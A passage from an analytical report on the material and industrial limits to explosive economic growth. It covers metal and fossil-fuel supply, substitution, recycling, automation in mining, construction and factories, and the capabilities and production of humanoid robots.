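However, Taylor's rule describes the mines that companies choose to build today. Those 2,296 deposits hold about 3 billion tonnes, enough to last nearly 50 years at the maximum rate. If capital earned 30% a year, an owner would want to empty a deposit in ten years instead of fifty and would build a much larger mine, though the space for trucks in the pit would limit how large.

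### Abundant metals and by-products

Iron and aluminium, the main structural metals, are in no danger of running out. Iron ore contains 30% to 65% iron, so the poorest ore takes only about twice as much digging per tonne of iron as the best. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. When bauxite, its usual ore, becomes expensive, producers could turn to common clays. The main cost of making more aluminium is electricity, at about 15 megawatt-hours a tonne.

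Nickel production is harder to expand because so little nickel is in rich ore. Binder cites a 2019 study by Priester and colleagues in which the richest tenth of deposits held 1.7% of the world's nickel, compared with 15% to 20% for iron and zinc.

Some metals come almost entirely from mines that exist to produce something else. Philibert and Arndt report that only one mine in the world, in Morocco, operates primarily for cobalt. The rest of the supply is a by-product of copper and nickel mining. A higher cobalt price does little to increase this supply, because cobalt earns too small a part of a copper mine's income to justify expanding the mine. If every industry grew at the same rate, the supply of by-products would grow too. Shortages arise when a new technology raises demand for a by-product much faster than demand for the main metal.

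Dysprosium, a rare-earth element that helps magnets keep their strength when hot, is a likely example, since robots and electric vehicles use many such magnets. It makes up 2% to 4% of these magnets' mass. Rare earths occur together in roughly fixed proportions, and Binder estimates that miners would have to process 50 to 100 times as much of the other rare earths as dysprosium. A rich enough economy could do this and discard the surplus, so dysprosium would be expensive but obtainable.

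Iridium, a by-product of platinum mining, is a more serious case. The world produces only 7 to 8 tonnes a year. Electrolysers make hydrogen from water, and one type needs about 400 kg of iridium per gigawatt, so the entire supply would be enough for less than 20 gigawatts a year. Another type needs no iridium, so the shortage would limit the first type more than hydrogen production as a whole.

### Oil, gas and coal

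Most copper stays in use, but people burn oil, so Binder estimates how much oil it takes to build an economy's capital. The world has extracted 1,572 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Roughly a third of past consumption, or 500 billion barrels, went into making today's buildings and machines. Building as much again would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including oil burned for other purposes in the meantime. An economy five times larger would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than remains.

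These figures assume that builders keep using oil as they did in the past. They also leave out how fast the oil would have to be produced, which would cause problems sooner. At 30% growth a year, the first doubling takes 2.6 years, so oil companies would have to produce 270 to 380 billion barrels a year, seven to ten times present output. An automated sector that started small would delay this problem for several doublings.

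Gas would last longer than oil, because the world has used 16% of its recoverable gas, compared with 51% of its oil. Binder expects gas to become a serious constraint when the economy is eight to ten times larger. Coal would not run out at any of these sizes, though miners would have to dig deeper and thinner seams. The carbon dioxide from coal would be a stronger reason to stop burning it, so an economy that grew this much would probably need other sources of energy well before it ran out of fossil fuels.

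### Mining the seabed

Potato-sized lumps of metal called nodules lie on the deep ocean floor. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a region of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, has an estimated 21 billion tonnes of them at depths of 4 to 6 km. They contain about 270 million tonnes of nickel, twice the reserves on land, and 230 million tonnes of copper, about a quarter of land reserves. Vehicles can collect the nodules without drilling or blasting and pump them up a pipe to a ship.

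No company had mined nodules commercially by the end of 2025, mainly for legal reasons. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters, had still not agreed on rules, and dozens of governments wanted a ban or a pause because the damage lasts so long. Tracks from a test in 1979 are still visible on the seabed. The United States does not belong to the Authority, and in January 2026 its ocean agency, NOAA, began to let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. A Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied that month. Early in 2026 a Japanese ship brought up mud containing rare earths from a depth of about 6 km.

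Seabed mining would have to grow enormously to add much to the supply of metals. Matching the nickel output of today's mines would take about 300 million tonnes of nodules a year. In its largest test, in 2022, The Metals Company lifted about 3,000 tonnes to the surface.

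## Substitution, recycling and using less material

Manufacturers can switch to a more common material, reuse old metal or redesign a product so that it needs less metal. Estimates of how much ore a larger economy would need usually assume that they will keep using each metal as they do now.

### Can common materials replace scarce ones?

In *The Age of Substitutability* (1976), Goeller and Weinberg argued that an industrial society could live well on materials that will practically never run out. Their society would be built mainly from glass, plastic, wood, cement, iron, aluminium and magnesium. They made exceptions for phosphorus, a few trace elements that crops need, and fossil fuels. Julian Simon quotes their conclusion that "energy is the ultimate raw material" in *Why Are Material-Technical Resource Forecasts So Often Wrong?*, a chapter of *The Ultimate Resource*. Aluminium is an example,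 since its main cost is electricity.

The physicist Robert Ayres replied in *On the Practical Limits to Substitution* (2005). Goeller and Weinberg's main example was mercury, which other materials had replaced in one use after another. Ayres objected that this history didn't prove that every material has a substitute, and that nothing else matches mercury in some of its uses. He saw plastics as another weak point because they need carbon and hydrogen, and he knew of no industrial way to make hydrocarbons from carbon dioxide. But chemists have known since the early 1900s how to turn carbon dioxide and hydrogen into methane. The process takes a lot of energy, which supports Goeller and Weinberg's view that energy is the real constraint.

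Phosphorus is a better objection, because every living thing needs it and no other element can replace it. Ayres thinks the ore will last a couple of hundred years with reasonable care. But most phosphorus goes into fertiliser, so demand depends mainly on the number of people to feed, and factories could multiply without using much more of it.

Goeller also wrote a chapter for the 1979 volume edited by Smith. According to the foreword, the chapter looks several hundred years ahead and ignores economic, legal and political obstacles. That approach is reasonable for asking whether an economy could ever run on common materials, but it doesn't establish how long the change would take.

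### Grading the substitutes for 62 metals

The most thorough check of the idea is *On the materials basis of modern society* (2013), by Graedel, Harper and colleagues at Yale. For each of 62 metals and metalloids, they identified the uses that together accounted for at least 80% of consumption in 2008, typically three to five uses. They then searched the technical literature and interviewed materials scientists and product designers to find the best substitute in each use. They graded each substitute's performance as exemplary, good, adequate or poor, and converted the grades into scores of 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5. A high score means the metal is hard to replace.

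About half of all tungsten, for example, goes into the hard carbides on cutting and mining tools. The best substitute there is boron nitride, which is rated adequate. Molybdenum or its alloys with nickel are good substitutes in lamp filaments, tool steels and turbine parts. Weighting these uses by the amount of tungsten each takes gives a score of about 53.

None of the 62 metals had exemplary substitutes in all its major uses. For a dozen, substitutes for the major uses were inadequate or didn't seem to exist. Copper, chromium, manganese and lead lacked good substitutes, while aluminium and zinc had better ones. The best substitute for a rare earth was usually another rare earth, which comes from the same mines and would run short at the same time.

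Graedel and colleagues conclude that higher prices often don't lead to substitution, because the available alternatives perform much worse. This is too pessimistic about copper, which manufacturers are now replacing because it is expensive. The study also compares materials within existing products, so it can miss cases where a new product replaces the old one. It rated europium as hard to replace because fluorescent lamps depended on it. LED lamps, which need far less europium, then displaced fluorescent ones, and the price of europium fell by more than 95% from its 2011 peak.

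A substitute's low grade also matters less for growth than it seems to. A car designer would consider a motor that is 30% bigger a poor substitute, but a factory owner who can't get any other motor would still buy it.

### Aluminium for copper

Aluminium has 61% of copper's conductivity, so an aluminium wire needs 1/0.61, or 1.64, times the cross-section of a copper wire to carry the same current with the same losses. Aluminium has only 30% of copper's density, so the thicker wire weighs 1.64 × 0.30, or about half, as much as the copper one.

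Low weight matters most in overhead lines. Power companies began hanging aluminium cables around 1900, and by mid-century they used them for almost all new long-distance lines. The extra thickness is a bigger drawback inside machines, where aluminium windings make motors and transformers about 1.3 times as large for the same output. Ayres adds that such motors would run hotter and less efficiently, and calls the switch only a theoretical possibility outside high-voltage lines. That was an exaggeration even in 2005, since many transformers already had aluminium windings.

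Connections are another problem. American builders wired about two million homes with aluminium between 1965 and the early 1970s, when copper was expensive. The soft metal worked loose under screws and formed an insulating layer of oxide, and some joints overheated and caused fires. Better alloys and connectors have since reduced the danger, but changing materials quickly can create similar problems in any industry.

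Copper's record price in early 2026 strengthened the case for switching to aluminium, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Why companies are swapping copper for aluminium* (2026). Huang (2026), in *Aluminum gains ground as high copper prices push substitution across industries*, reports that makers of cars, power equipment and appliances are replacing copper. An executive at the cable maker Nexans says customers start to buy aluminium when copper costs about 3.5 times as much per tonne, according to TMTPost's *小摩：欧车企跟进“以铝代铜”浪潮，今年或冲击全球2%铜需求* (2026). The ratio was above 4.2 in July 2026.

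These ratios roughly show how much extra buyers will pay for copper. An aluminium wire weighs half as much as a copper wire that carries the same current, so at a price ratio of 3.5 the copper in a cable costs seven times as much as the aluminium that could replace it. Most buyers still choose copper up to that ratio because switching to aluminium would mean thicker cables, new connectors and redesigned machines.

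JPMorgan expects the switch from copper to aluminium to affect about 2% of world copper demand in 2026, TMTPost reports. If demand were growing 30% a year, it would make up that loss in four weeks. But a much higher copper price would speed up the switch, and aluminium makers could supply the metal. People have mined 800 million tonnes of copper so far, and mining that much again would take 35 years at today's rate. If aluminium could do all of copper's jobs, 400 million tonnes of aluminium would be enough, which is a little over five years of present output. The real saving would be smaller, because some copper goes into pipes, alloys and compact motors, where a tonne of aluminium replaces less copper.

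### Batteries without cobalt

Many lithium-ion batteries have a positive electrode that contains nickel and cobalt. John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas showed in the mid-1990s that the electrode could be made with lithium iron phosphate (LFP) instead. LFP conducts electricity poorly, so manufacturers had to learn to make very small particles of it and coat them with carbon.

An LFP battery stores roughly a fifth to a third less energy per kilogram, so an electric car needs a heavier battery to go as far. However, LFP is cheaper, lasts longer and is less likely to catch fire. It took about 25 years to get from the laboratory to a large market, but its share of the electric-car battery market then rose from under a fifth in 2020 to nearly half in 2024, by the International Energy Agency's figures. Most of the growth was in China, where manufacturers already knew how to make LFP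 and had learned to pack the cells more tightly.

LFP batteries add slightly to demand for phosphorus, the element that worried Ayres. A terawatt-hour of these batteries, about the total battery capacity of all the electric vehicles sold in 2024, contains roughly 0.4 million tonnes of phosphorus, a little over 1% of the amount mined each year.

### Motors without rare earths

The strongest permanent magnets contain neodymium, a rare earth, and were developed as a substitute for magnets containing cobalt. Many strong magnets contained cobalt in the 1970s. When war in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, made cobalt scarce, scientists at General Motors and elsewhere developed magnets without it, according to The Conversation. General Motors and the Japanese company Sumitomo both announced neodymium magnets in 1983, about five years after the shortage, and were selling them a few years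 later. Motor makers came to depend on rare earths instead of cobalt.

Ferrite magnets, which consist mostly of iron oxide, are cheap and common, but hold only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets of the same volume. A motor can also work without permanent magnets if current in a coil or metal cage creates the magnetic field they would otherwise provide. Such motors are usually a little less efficient, and the coils need extra copper. Renault has sold electric cars with magnet-free motors since 2012. Tesla started with them too, but chose magnets for its Model 3 in 2017 to save energy.

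Manufacturers can also remove just the scarcest ingredient from a material. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Honda and Daido Steel developed a neodymium magnet without dysprosium, and Honda used it in a hybrid car in 2016.

Robots would be harder to redesign without neodymium than pumps or conveyor belts, which can use bigger motors. A robot's elbow and shoulder motors have to lift its wrist motor, so if the wrist motor is heavier, they have to be stronger too. A builder short of neodymium could save it for robots and use motors without it everywhere else.

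| Switch | Main penalty | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Copper to aluminium in overhead lines | 64% more cross-section | Several decades |
| Cobalt to iron phosphate in car batteries | A fifth to a third less energy per kilogram | About 25 years to reach a large market, then 4 years to go from under a fifth of it to nearly half |
| Cobalt to neodymium in strong magnets | Dependence on rare earths | About 5 years to invent, a few more to sell |
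| Neodymium magnets with dysprosium to ones without, at Honda | Redesigned motor | About 6 years |

An economy growing 30% a year would expand nearly fivefold during a six-year switch to a substitute, so inventing one after a shortage begins could take too long. Adopting an existing substitute would be easier than in a slow-growing economy, because more of the equipment would be new. If the number of machines doubles every year, at least half are less than a year old, and a new design can spread through most of the stock in two or three years. But the factories that make the substitute would have to expand just as fast.

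### What recycling can supply

A metal's "recycling rate" can mean either its end-of-life rate or its recycled content. The end-of-life rate is the share of the metal in discarded products that recyclers recover. Recycled content is the share of scrap in the metal that manufacturers buy. That scrap usually includes factory offcuts as well as old products.

A 2011 United Nations report led by Thomas Graedel examined 60 metals and found end-of-life recycling rates above 50% for 18 of them and below 1% for 34. Recyclers recover most lead because products such as car batteries contain a lot of it in one piece. According to No Tech Magazine's *Metals Used in High-Tech Products Face Future Supply Risks* (2015), the rare metals in modern electronics are much harder to recycle. A phone may contain dozens of metals, some in amounts too small to be worth separating.

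Recycled metal is also often less pure. *Sustainable metals* (2024) notes that most recycling today is downcycling, which turns scrap into a lower-grade product. When a shredded car goes into a steel furnace, for example, copper from its wiring dissolves in the steel and is very hard to remove. The steel is then good enough for reinforcing bars but not for new car bodies.

Better sorting and chemistry could fix much of this, but even perfect recycling has a limit that depends on growth. Suppose that every product lasts L years and that the use of a metal grows at a continuous rate g. The products people discard today contain the metal that manufacturers used L years ago, when they used only e^(−gL) times as much as now. Scrap can therefore supply at most this share of current need:

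s = e^(−gL)

The table gives the maximum share, which assumes that recyclers recover all of the metal. If they recover only half, the share is half as large. The calculation converts yearly growth to a continuous rate.

| Growth in use per year | Goods that last 2 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3% | 94% | 74% | 41% |
| 10% | 83% | 39% | 6% |
| 30% | 59% | 7% | 0.04% |
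| 100% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.0000001% |

Most copper goes into products that last for decades, so the 41% is close to the most that old copper products could supply at the present growth rate. If use doubled every year, products that last 30 years would supply about a billionth of the metal needed. Real products have a mix of lifetimes, and at high growth rates nearly all the scrap would come from the shortest-lived ones. If a tenth of the metal went into products that last two years and the rest into products that last 30, scrap could supply 2.5% of the metal needed when use doubles every year.

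Graedel and colleagues report, for example, that in 2005, during China's steel boom, more than ten times as much nickel went into new products there as came out of old ones. Recyclers were fairly well organised, but most of the nickel they recycled was manufacturing scrap.

Even the 25% for two-year goods contributes less to growth than it appears to, because all of that metal replaces goods that have just been discarded. With perfect recycling, mining would equal the growth in the stock of metal in use. That growth is zero in a steady economy, but in an economy that doubles within a year it is as large as the whole existing stock.

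Stiglitz, in the volume edited by Smith, listed conditions that must all hold before a shortage of a natural resource becomes a serious problem. The resource must be essential, its known supply must be small compared with yearly use, and people must be unable to recycle it, replace it or use it more efficiently. Many metals meet neither the supply condition nor the recycling condition today, but fast growth would bring them close to meeting both.

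### Scrapping what already exists

A small automated sector could get around the recycling limit for a while by taking metal from the rest of the economy. The world's 1.5 billion or so cars contain around 30 million tonnes of copper, assuming 20 kg each. An automated sector that started with 8 million tonnes could more than quadruple its copper without any mining by buying and scrapping all the cars.

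This would be expensive at first, because owners would want to be paid for working cars, not just scrap. Disused buildings, old power stations and worn-out machines would be cheaper. But once the automated sector was as large as the rest of the economy, scrapping everything else would provide metal for only one more doubling.

### Using less material for each product

Designers can often make the same product with less material. An older National Academies Press volume describes an office building that took 35,000 tons of steel and would have needed 100,000 tons 30 years earlier. It also reports that glass bottles and aluminium cans had become 30% lighter in 20 years. On average, the steel needed for the building fell by 3.4% a year, and the weight of the bottles and cans fell by 1.8% a year. If demand for office buildings grew by 30% a year, it would cancel the 30-year saving in steel in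 about four years.

Some products have improved faster. Solar manufacturers used about 16 grams of silicon for each watt of capacity in 2004 and about 2 grams in 2023, according to the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems. This fall of about 10% a year came mostly from thinner wafers, less wasted silicon and more efficient cells. It can't continue forever, because a wafer has to be thick enough to absorb light and survive handling. Ayres makes the same point about vehicles, which will always need a minimum mass to hold their passengers or freight.

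Whole economies have saved material much more slowly. The UN's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* adds up all the biomass, fossil fuels, metal ores and other minerals that people extract. The total rose from about 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to 107 billion in 2024, or 2.3% a year. World output grew roughly fivefold over the same period, so material use per dollar fell by a little under a third. Without new policies, the UN expects total extraction to be 60% higher in 2060 than in 2020.

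Economists call it relative decoupling when material use grows more slowly than output, and absolute decoupling when total material use falls while output grows. In 2020 Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies of how economic growth relates to resource use and emissions, and found that relative decoupling of materials was common and absolute decoupling was rare. Tere Vadén and colleagues reviewed 179 articles the same year and found no evidence of absolute decoupling of resource use across a whole economy.

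Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues in *More from Less* (2019) that the United States has grown its economy while using less material. By 2015, Americans were using about 15% less steel than in 2000, and aluminium and copper use had fallen 32% and 40% from their peaks. McAfee credits competition, which rewards companies for buying less material, and computers, which help them do it.

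The anthropologist Jason Hickel objects that these figures leave out the metal in imported finished goods. McAfee's totals don't include the steel in a car imported from Mexico, for example. Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues (2015) corrected for this by calculating material footprints, which count all the raw materials extracted anywhere in the world to make what a country consumes. Across 186 countries, a 10% rise in a country's output went with a 6% rise in its footprint. The footprints of several rich countries kept growing even though they seemed to be using less material at home. But footprints count a tonne of gravel the same as a tonne of copper ore, even though copper ore is scarcer.

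McAfee and Hickel are partly measuring different things. McAfee's figures are good evidence that American factories and builders buy less metal than they used to, but they can't show that the world economy could grow while using less. Imports and exports cancel out for the world as a whole, and its total use has kept rising.

Their dispute matters less for an economy in explosive growth, because both sides' figures imply savings far too small to offset that growth. For material use to grow only 3% a year while output grew 30%, material use per dollar of output would have to fall by 21% every year. If Wiedmann's relationship held, 30% growth in output would raise material use by 17% a year, so material use would double about every four and a half years instead of every 2.6. That is still several times faster than mining has ever grown for long.

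As people get richer, they spend more on services, and their need for metal eventually levels off. Graedel and colleagues cite evidence that the amount of iron in use per person has stopped rising in several rich countries. Demand may not level off in an automated industrial sector, because factories that build more factories would keep needing more metal as long as their owners kept reinvesting.

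Computing is the main exception. Epoch AI estimates that the best AI chips do about 40% more calculations per unit of energy each year. A company that kept replacing its chips could therefore expand its computing by more than 30% a year without more power lines or transformers. If much of the growth in output came from software and research, the value of output could rise considerably faster than the economy's use of metal. Robots, excavators and furnaces have not improved comparably in how much work they do per tonne of metal.

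## What automated mines, building sites and factories have achieved

Automation can get more work out of a truck or excavator of the same design, because a driverless machine keeps running through breaks and shift changes. Mining companies have been trying this on a large scale the longest.

### Driverless mines

Rio Tinto began testing driverless haul trucks in 2008 in the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia. The trucks navigate by satellite and detect obstacles with radar and lasers, while controllers watch them from Perth, about 1,500 km away. The company also runs driverless trains from the mines to the ports. Caterpillar, one of the two main suppliers of driverless haul trucks, had about 690 at work in customers' mines at the end of 2024. It plans to have more than 2,000 by 2030, which would mean growth of about 20% a year.

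Chinese coal mines adopted driverless trucks later but are expanding their use faster. In May 2025 the power company Huaneng put 100 driverless electric trucks to work at its Yimin mine in Inner Mongolia. Eacon, a Beijing company that automates trucks for several mines, passed 1,000 vehicles the same year.

The mining companies report useful but modest gains. Rio Tinto said that each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost 15% less. Fortescue, another Pilbara miner, reported a 30% productivity gain, and Huaneng reported 20%. A company can choose which trucks and which year to compare, and outsiders rarely see the underlying records. Juliana Parreira of the University of British Columbia (2013) simulated a pit with both kinds of truck and found that the driverless ones moved about a fifth more rock. Her result supports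 the companies' claims, but a simulation leaves out many problems that occur in a real pit.

If a truck with a driver works about 6,000 hours a year, 700 extra hours is a 12% gain. An economy growing 30% a year would match that gain in five months and Fortescue's 30% gain in a year.

Rio Tinto's total output is a better measure of automation's effect than hours per truck, and it barely changed. The Pilbara mines shipped 330 million tonnes of ore in 2017, when about a fifth of the trucks were driverless, and 329 million in 2024, when most were. Railways, ports, approvals for new pits and Chinese demand all limit shipments, so Rio Tinto's gains came mainly from lower costs.

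Automated rigs drill patterns of blast holes by themselves, and one operator can supervise several rigs from a distant control room. Automation saves more time underground, because people have to leave before each blast and wait for the fumes to clear. The Australian company Resolute hoped that driverless loaders and trucks would cut mining costs by about 30% at Syama, a gold mine in Mali. In late 2019 a crack in the roaster, the furnace that prepares the ore for gold extraction, stopped processing for weeks, and more ore from the automated mine would not have helped.

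People still repair the trucks, change tyres, maintain roads and load explosives, and they operate most of the excavators that fill the trucks. They also build the mines. Rio Tinto designed its Gudai-Darri mine around driverless trucks, trains and drills, and approved it in November 2018. The mine shipped its first ore in June 2022, about three and a half years later. It was behind schedule, partly because the company couldn't find enough skilled construction workers.

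### Robots on building sites

Earthmoving is the construction work that most resembles mining. At Naruse Dam in northern Japan, the contractor Kajima has used up to 14 driverless bulldozers, rollers and dump trucks at a time, with three or four people supervising them. These machines built much of the dam's main structure. The job suited them because they could repeat the same passes over a closed site. But the Japanese government had been planning the dam since at least the 1990s, so faster machines could shorten only the last few years of the project.

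Ordinary building sites are less orderly. The American start-up Bedrock Robotics installed its software on excavators at a 130-acre factory site, where they loaded about 50,000 cubic metres of earth into dump trucks driven by people.

Solar farms should be the easiest place for robots, because the work is repetitive. The power company AES says its Maximo robot can halve the time and cost of mounting solar panels. A few Maximo robots mounted 100 megawatts of panels at Bellefield in California, a tenth of the solar capacity AES plans there. Sarcos, a rival, tested a similar machine in the field but gave up on it in late 2023 to concentrate on software.

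Faster mounting doesn't shorten the whole project much. Suppose mounting normally takes four months and a robot halves that. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its application for a grid connection to operation, so the robot would save about 3% of the total time.

Bricklaying robots are fast but have made little difference to house building. SAM100, from the American company Construction Robotics, can lay several times as many bricks in a day as a mason, but needs a mason beside it to tidy the mortar and build the corners. Hadrian X, a truck-mounted machine from the Australian company FBR, put up the walls of a three-bedroom house in under three days in 2018. Its inventor began working on the idea in the mid-2000s, when Perth was short of bricklayers, but twenty years later the machine had built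 only a small number of houses.

The largest test of 3D printing is a development of 100 houses near Austin, Texas, by the printing company ICON and the builder Lennar. A printer built the walls by squeezing out concrete in layers, which took about three weeks per house. Other crews laid the foundations and installed the roofs, wiring, plumbing and windows in the usual way. ICON began printing in late 2022 and had nearly finished in the summer of 2024. An American house normally takes seven to nine months to build, and most of that time goes to work other than the walls.

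Some ventures failed. The builders of a 3D-printed house in Muscatine, Iowa, demolished it in 2023 because its concrete was weaker than the design required. Katerra, an American company that tried to build houses in automated factories, raised about $2 billion but shut down in 2021.

Construction companies usually report their robots' speed in bricks, panels or cubic metres per hour. There is little evidence that robots have made whole projects finish sooner. A robot that speeds up one trade often makes the next crew the bottleneck, and contractors gain nothing from finishing the walls early if the electricians can't come until the following month.

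### Factories that run in the dark

A "lights-out" factory can run without people on the production floor. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to make parts for other robots since the early 2000s, and some of its lines can run unattended for up to 30 days. People still do much of the final assembly, including threading flexible cables through the robots' arms. Xiaomi says its Beijing plant makes 10 million phones a year with no production workers on the lines, though engineers maintain the equipment.

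Unlike most factories, these plants make large numbers of nearly identical products. *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Abel, 2026) cites an industry average of 151 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers worldwide, or about one robot for every 66 workers.

Tesla tried to automate too much when it began making the Model 3, as Elon Musk admitted in 2018. One robot was supposed to place soft fibreglass mats on battery packs but kept failing to pick them up. Tesla removed some of the machines, hired more people and reached its target of 5,000 cars a week about six months late.

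Automating a factory does not necessarily make it quicker to build. In December 2022 the Swiss company ABB opened a plant in Shanghai where robots help make robots. Construction had taken more than three years, though the pandemic caused some of the delay. Chip fabs are also highly automated, with overhead vehicles carrying wafers between machines, and they are among the slowest factories to build.

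Tesla and the American start-up Figure AI intend to use robots on the lines that will build their humanoids, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. So far these are plans, and other companies would still make the motors, chips and steel.

### What general-purpose robots can do

Most of the machines described so far do one job in a place that people have set up for them. Replacing all human labour would take robots that can do many jobs in unfamiliar places. Such robots improved quickly in 2026.

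In November Google DeepMind announced a trial on active production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots made by the American company Apptronik picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers for the line, succeeding 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). One AI model followed the workflow and another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes it as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model, a type that turns camera images and instructions into movements.

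The trial is good evidence that a humanoid can do a narrow but real job in a working factory, but weak evidence about cost or output. Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or the pace of the line, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Abel adds that people do this task with almost no errors. If 96% is the success rate for one bracket and a car needs ten, the robots would get all ten right on only about two-thirds of cars. A factory could add a person or a camera to catch the mistakes, but that would reduce the savings.

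The same model did less well on some laboratory tasks. It closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The earlier model had never managed the lid or the dustpan, so progress was fast even where the new model was still unreliable.

General language models can control robots too, by writing code. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model practised each of ten tasks five times, keeping its notes and code, then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor every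 time. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

This test shows that a model with little practice can transfer a skill to a new room. The skill might still fail with real objects, which slip, bend and break in ways that simulators reproduce badly. The success rate also doesn't measure whether the robot worked fast enough to be worth using.

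Tests on real robots give lower scores. The robotics company XDOF had AI models control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41.2% on average, up from 19.6% for OpenAI's leading model two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It was the first model to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

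Speed and cost are still serious problems for language models that control robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks in another real-robot test. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, calculates that if progress continued for a year at the pace of the three months since September, the success rate would reach nine in ten, at about three minutes and $12 a task. At the average pace of the past two years, the success rate would reach only about one in four. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, but even the slower pace would make these systems much more useful within a few years.

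MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, quotes an assessment that humanoid robots in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". A robot that worked at half speed for 20 hours a day could do more than a person on an eight-hour shift, if it rarely needed help.

### How many humanoids factories can make

Denain and Rivière estimate in their report for Epoch AI that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend much, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, was about 570,000 and had been doubling only every eight years.

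Growth has slowed slightly since then but is still very fast. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), from the firm that supplied those figures, forecasts more than 50,000 for the year. That would be about three times the 2025 total, equivalent to doubling every seven months.

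Nobody knows precisely how many humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint counted just over 22,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives a rival firm's count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's figure of more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports an even higher figure from the head of another Chinese industry body. The organisations probably disagree about what counts as a humanoid, since some models have wheels instead of legs.

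Few of these robots do industrial work. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. One of the firm's analysts said that industrial use was still mostly experimental, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Counterpoint had earlier forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car making would account for 72% of installations in 2027, which now looks optimistic.

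If demand for humanoid robots rose sharply, precision reducers would probably be the first component to run short. A reducer is a compact set of gears that slows an electric motor's fast rotation and increases its turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each component by the number that one robot needs.

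| Component | Humanoids a year if robots took the whole supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for joints such as the hips | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, for joints such as the elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and other tight spaces | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint position | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
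| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, for example, which is enough for 500,000 robots with six each, as in the calculation. The real limit is lower because other industries need reducers too. It could be lower still for robots with skilful hands, since Tesla's latest design has around 50 actuators (motor units) in each hand. That could triple the number of reducers per robot, though fingers take much smaller ones than hips do.

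If output of humanoid robots kept tripling every year, it would reach 500,000 in 2028, but IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that shipments will not pass 510,000 until 2030. Making the robots' reducers requires accuracy to within micrometres but no cleanroom. Denain and Rivière expect existing plans to double reducer output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, and they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand surges.

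They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand jumps at the end of 2027. Much of 2028 would go into building factories. They consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck, especially with reducers. Applying wartime growth rates to robots gives a higher range of 10 to 30 million, but that method doesn't account for particular components.

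The scenario starts from output of about 200,000 humanoid robots a year at the end of 2027. Output in the third quarter of 2026 was at an annual rate of about 64,000, so it would have to double roughly every ten months to reach that level. Output has recently grown faster than that, but recent buyers mostly wanted robots for shows and laboratories, and that market could become saturated.

Factory space and workers would not be much of an obstacle. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet (10 km²) of floor space, half as much as American car assembly plants have. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. They assume ordinary human managers and workers throughout, with no help from the new robots, so their estimates are conservative for later years.

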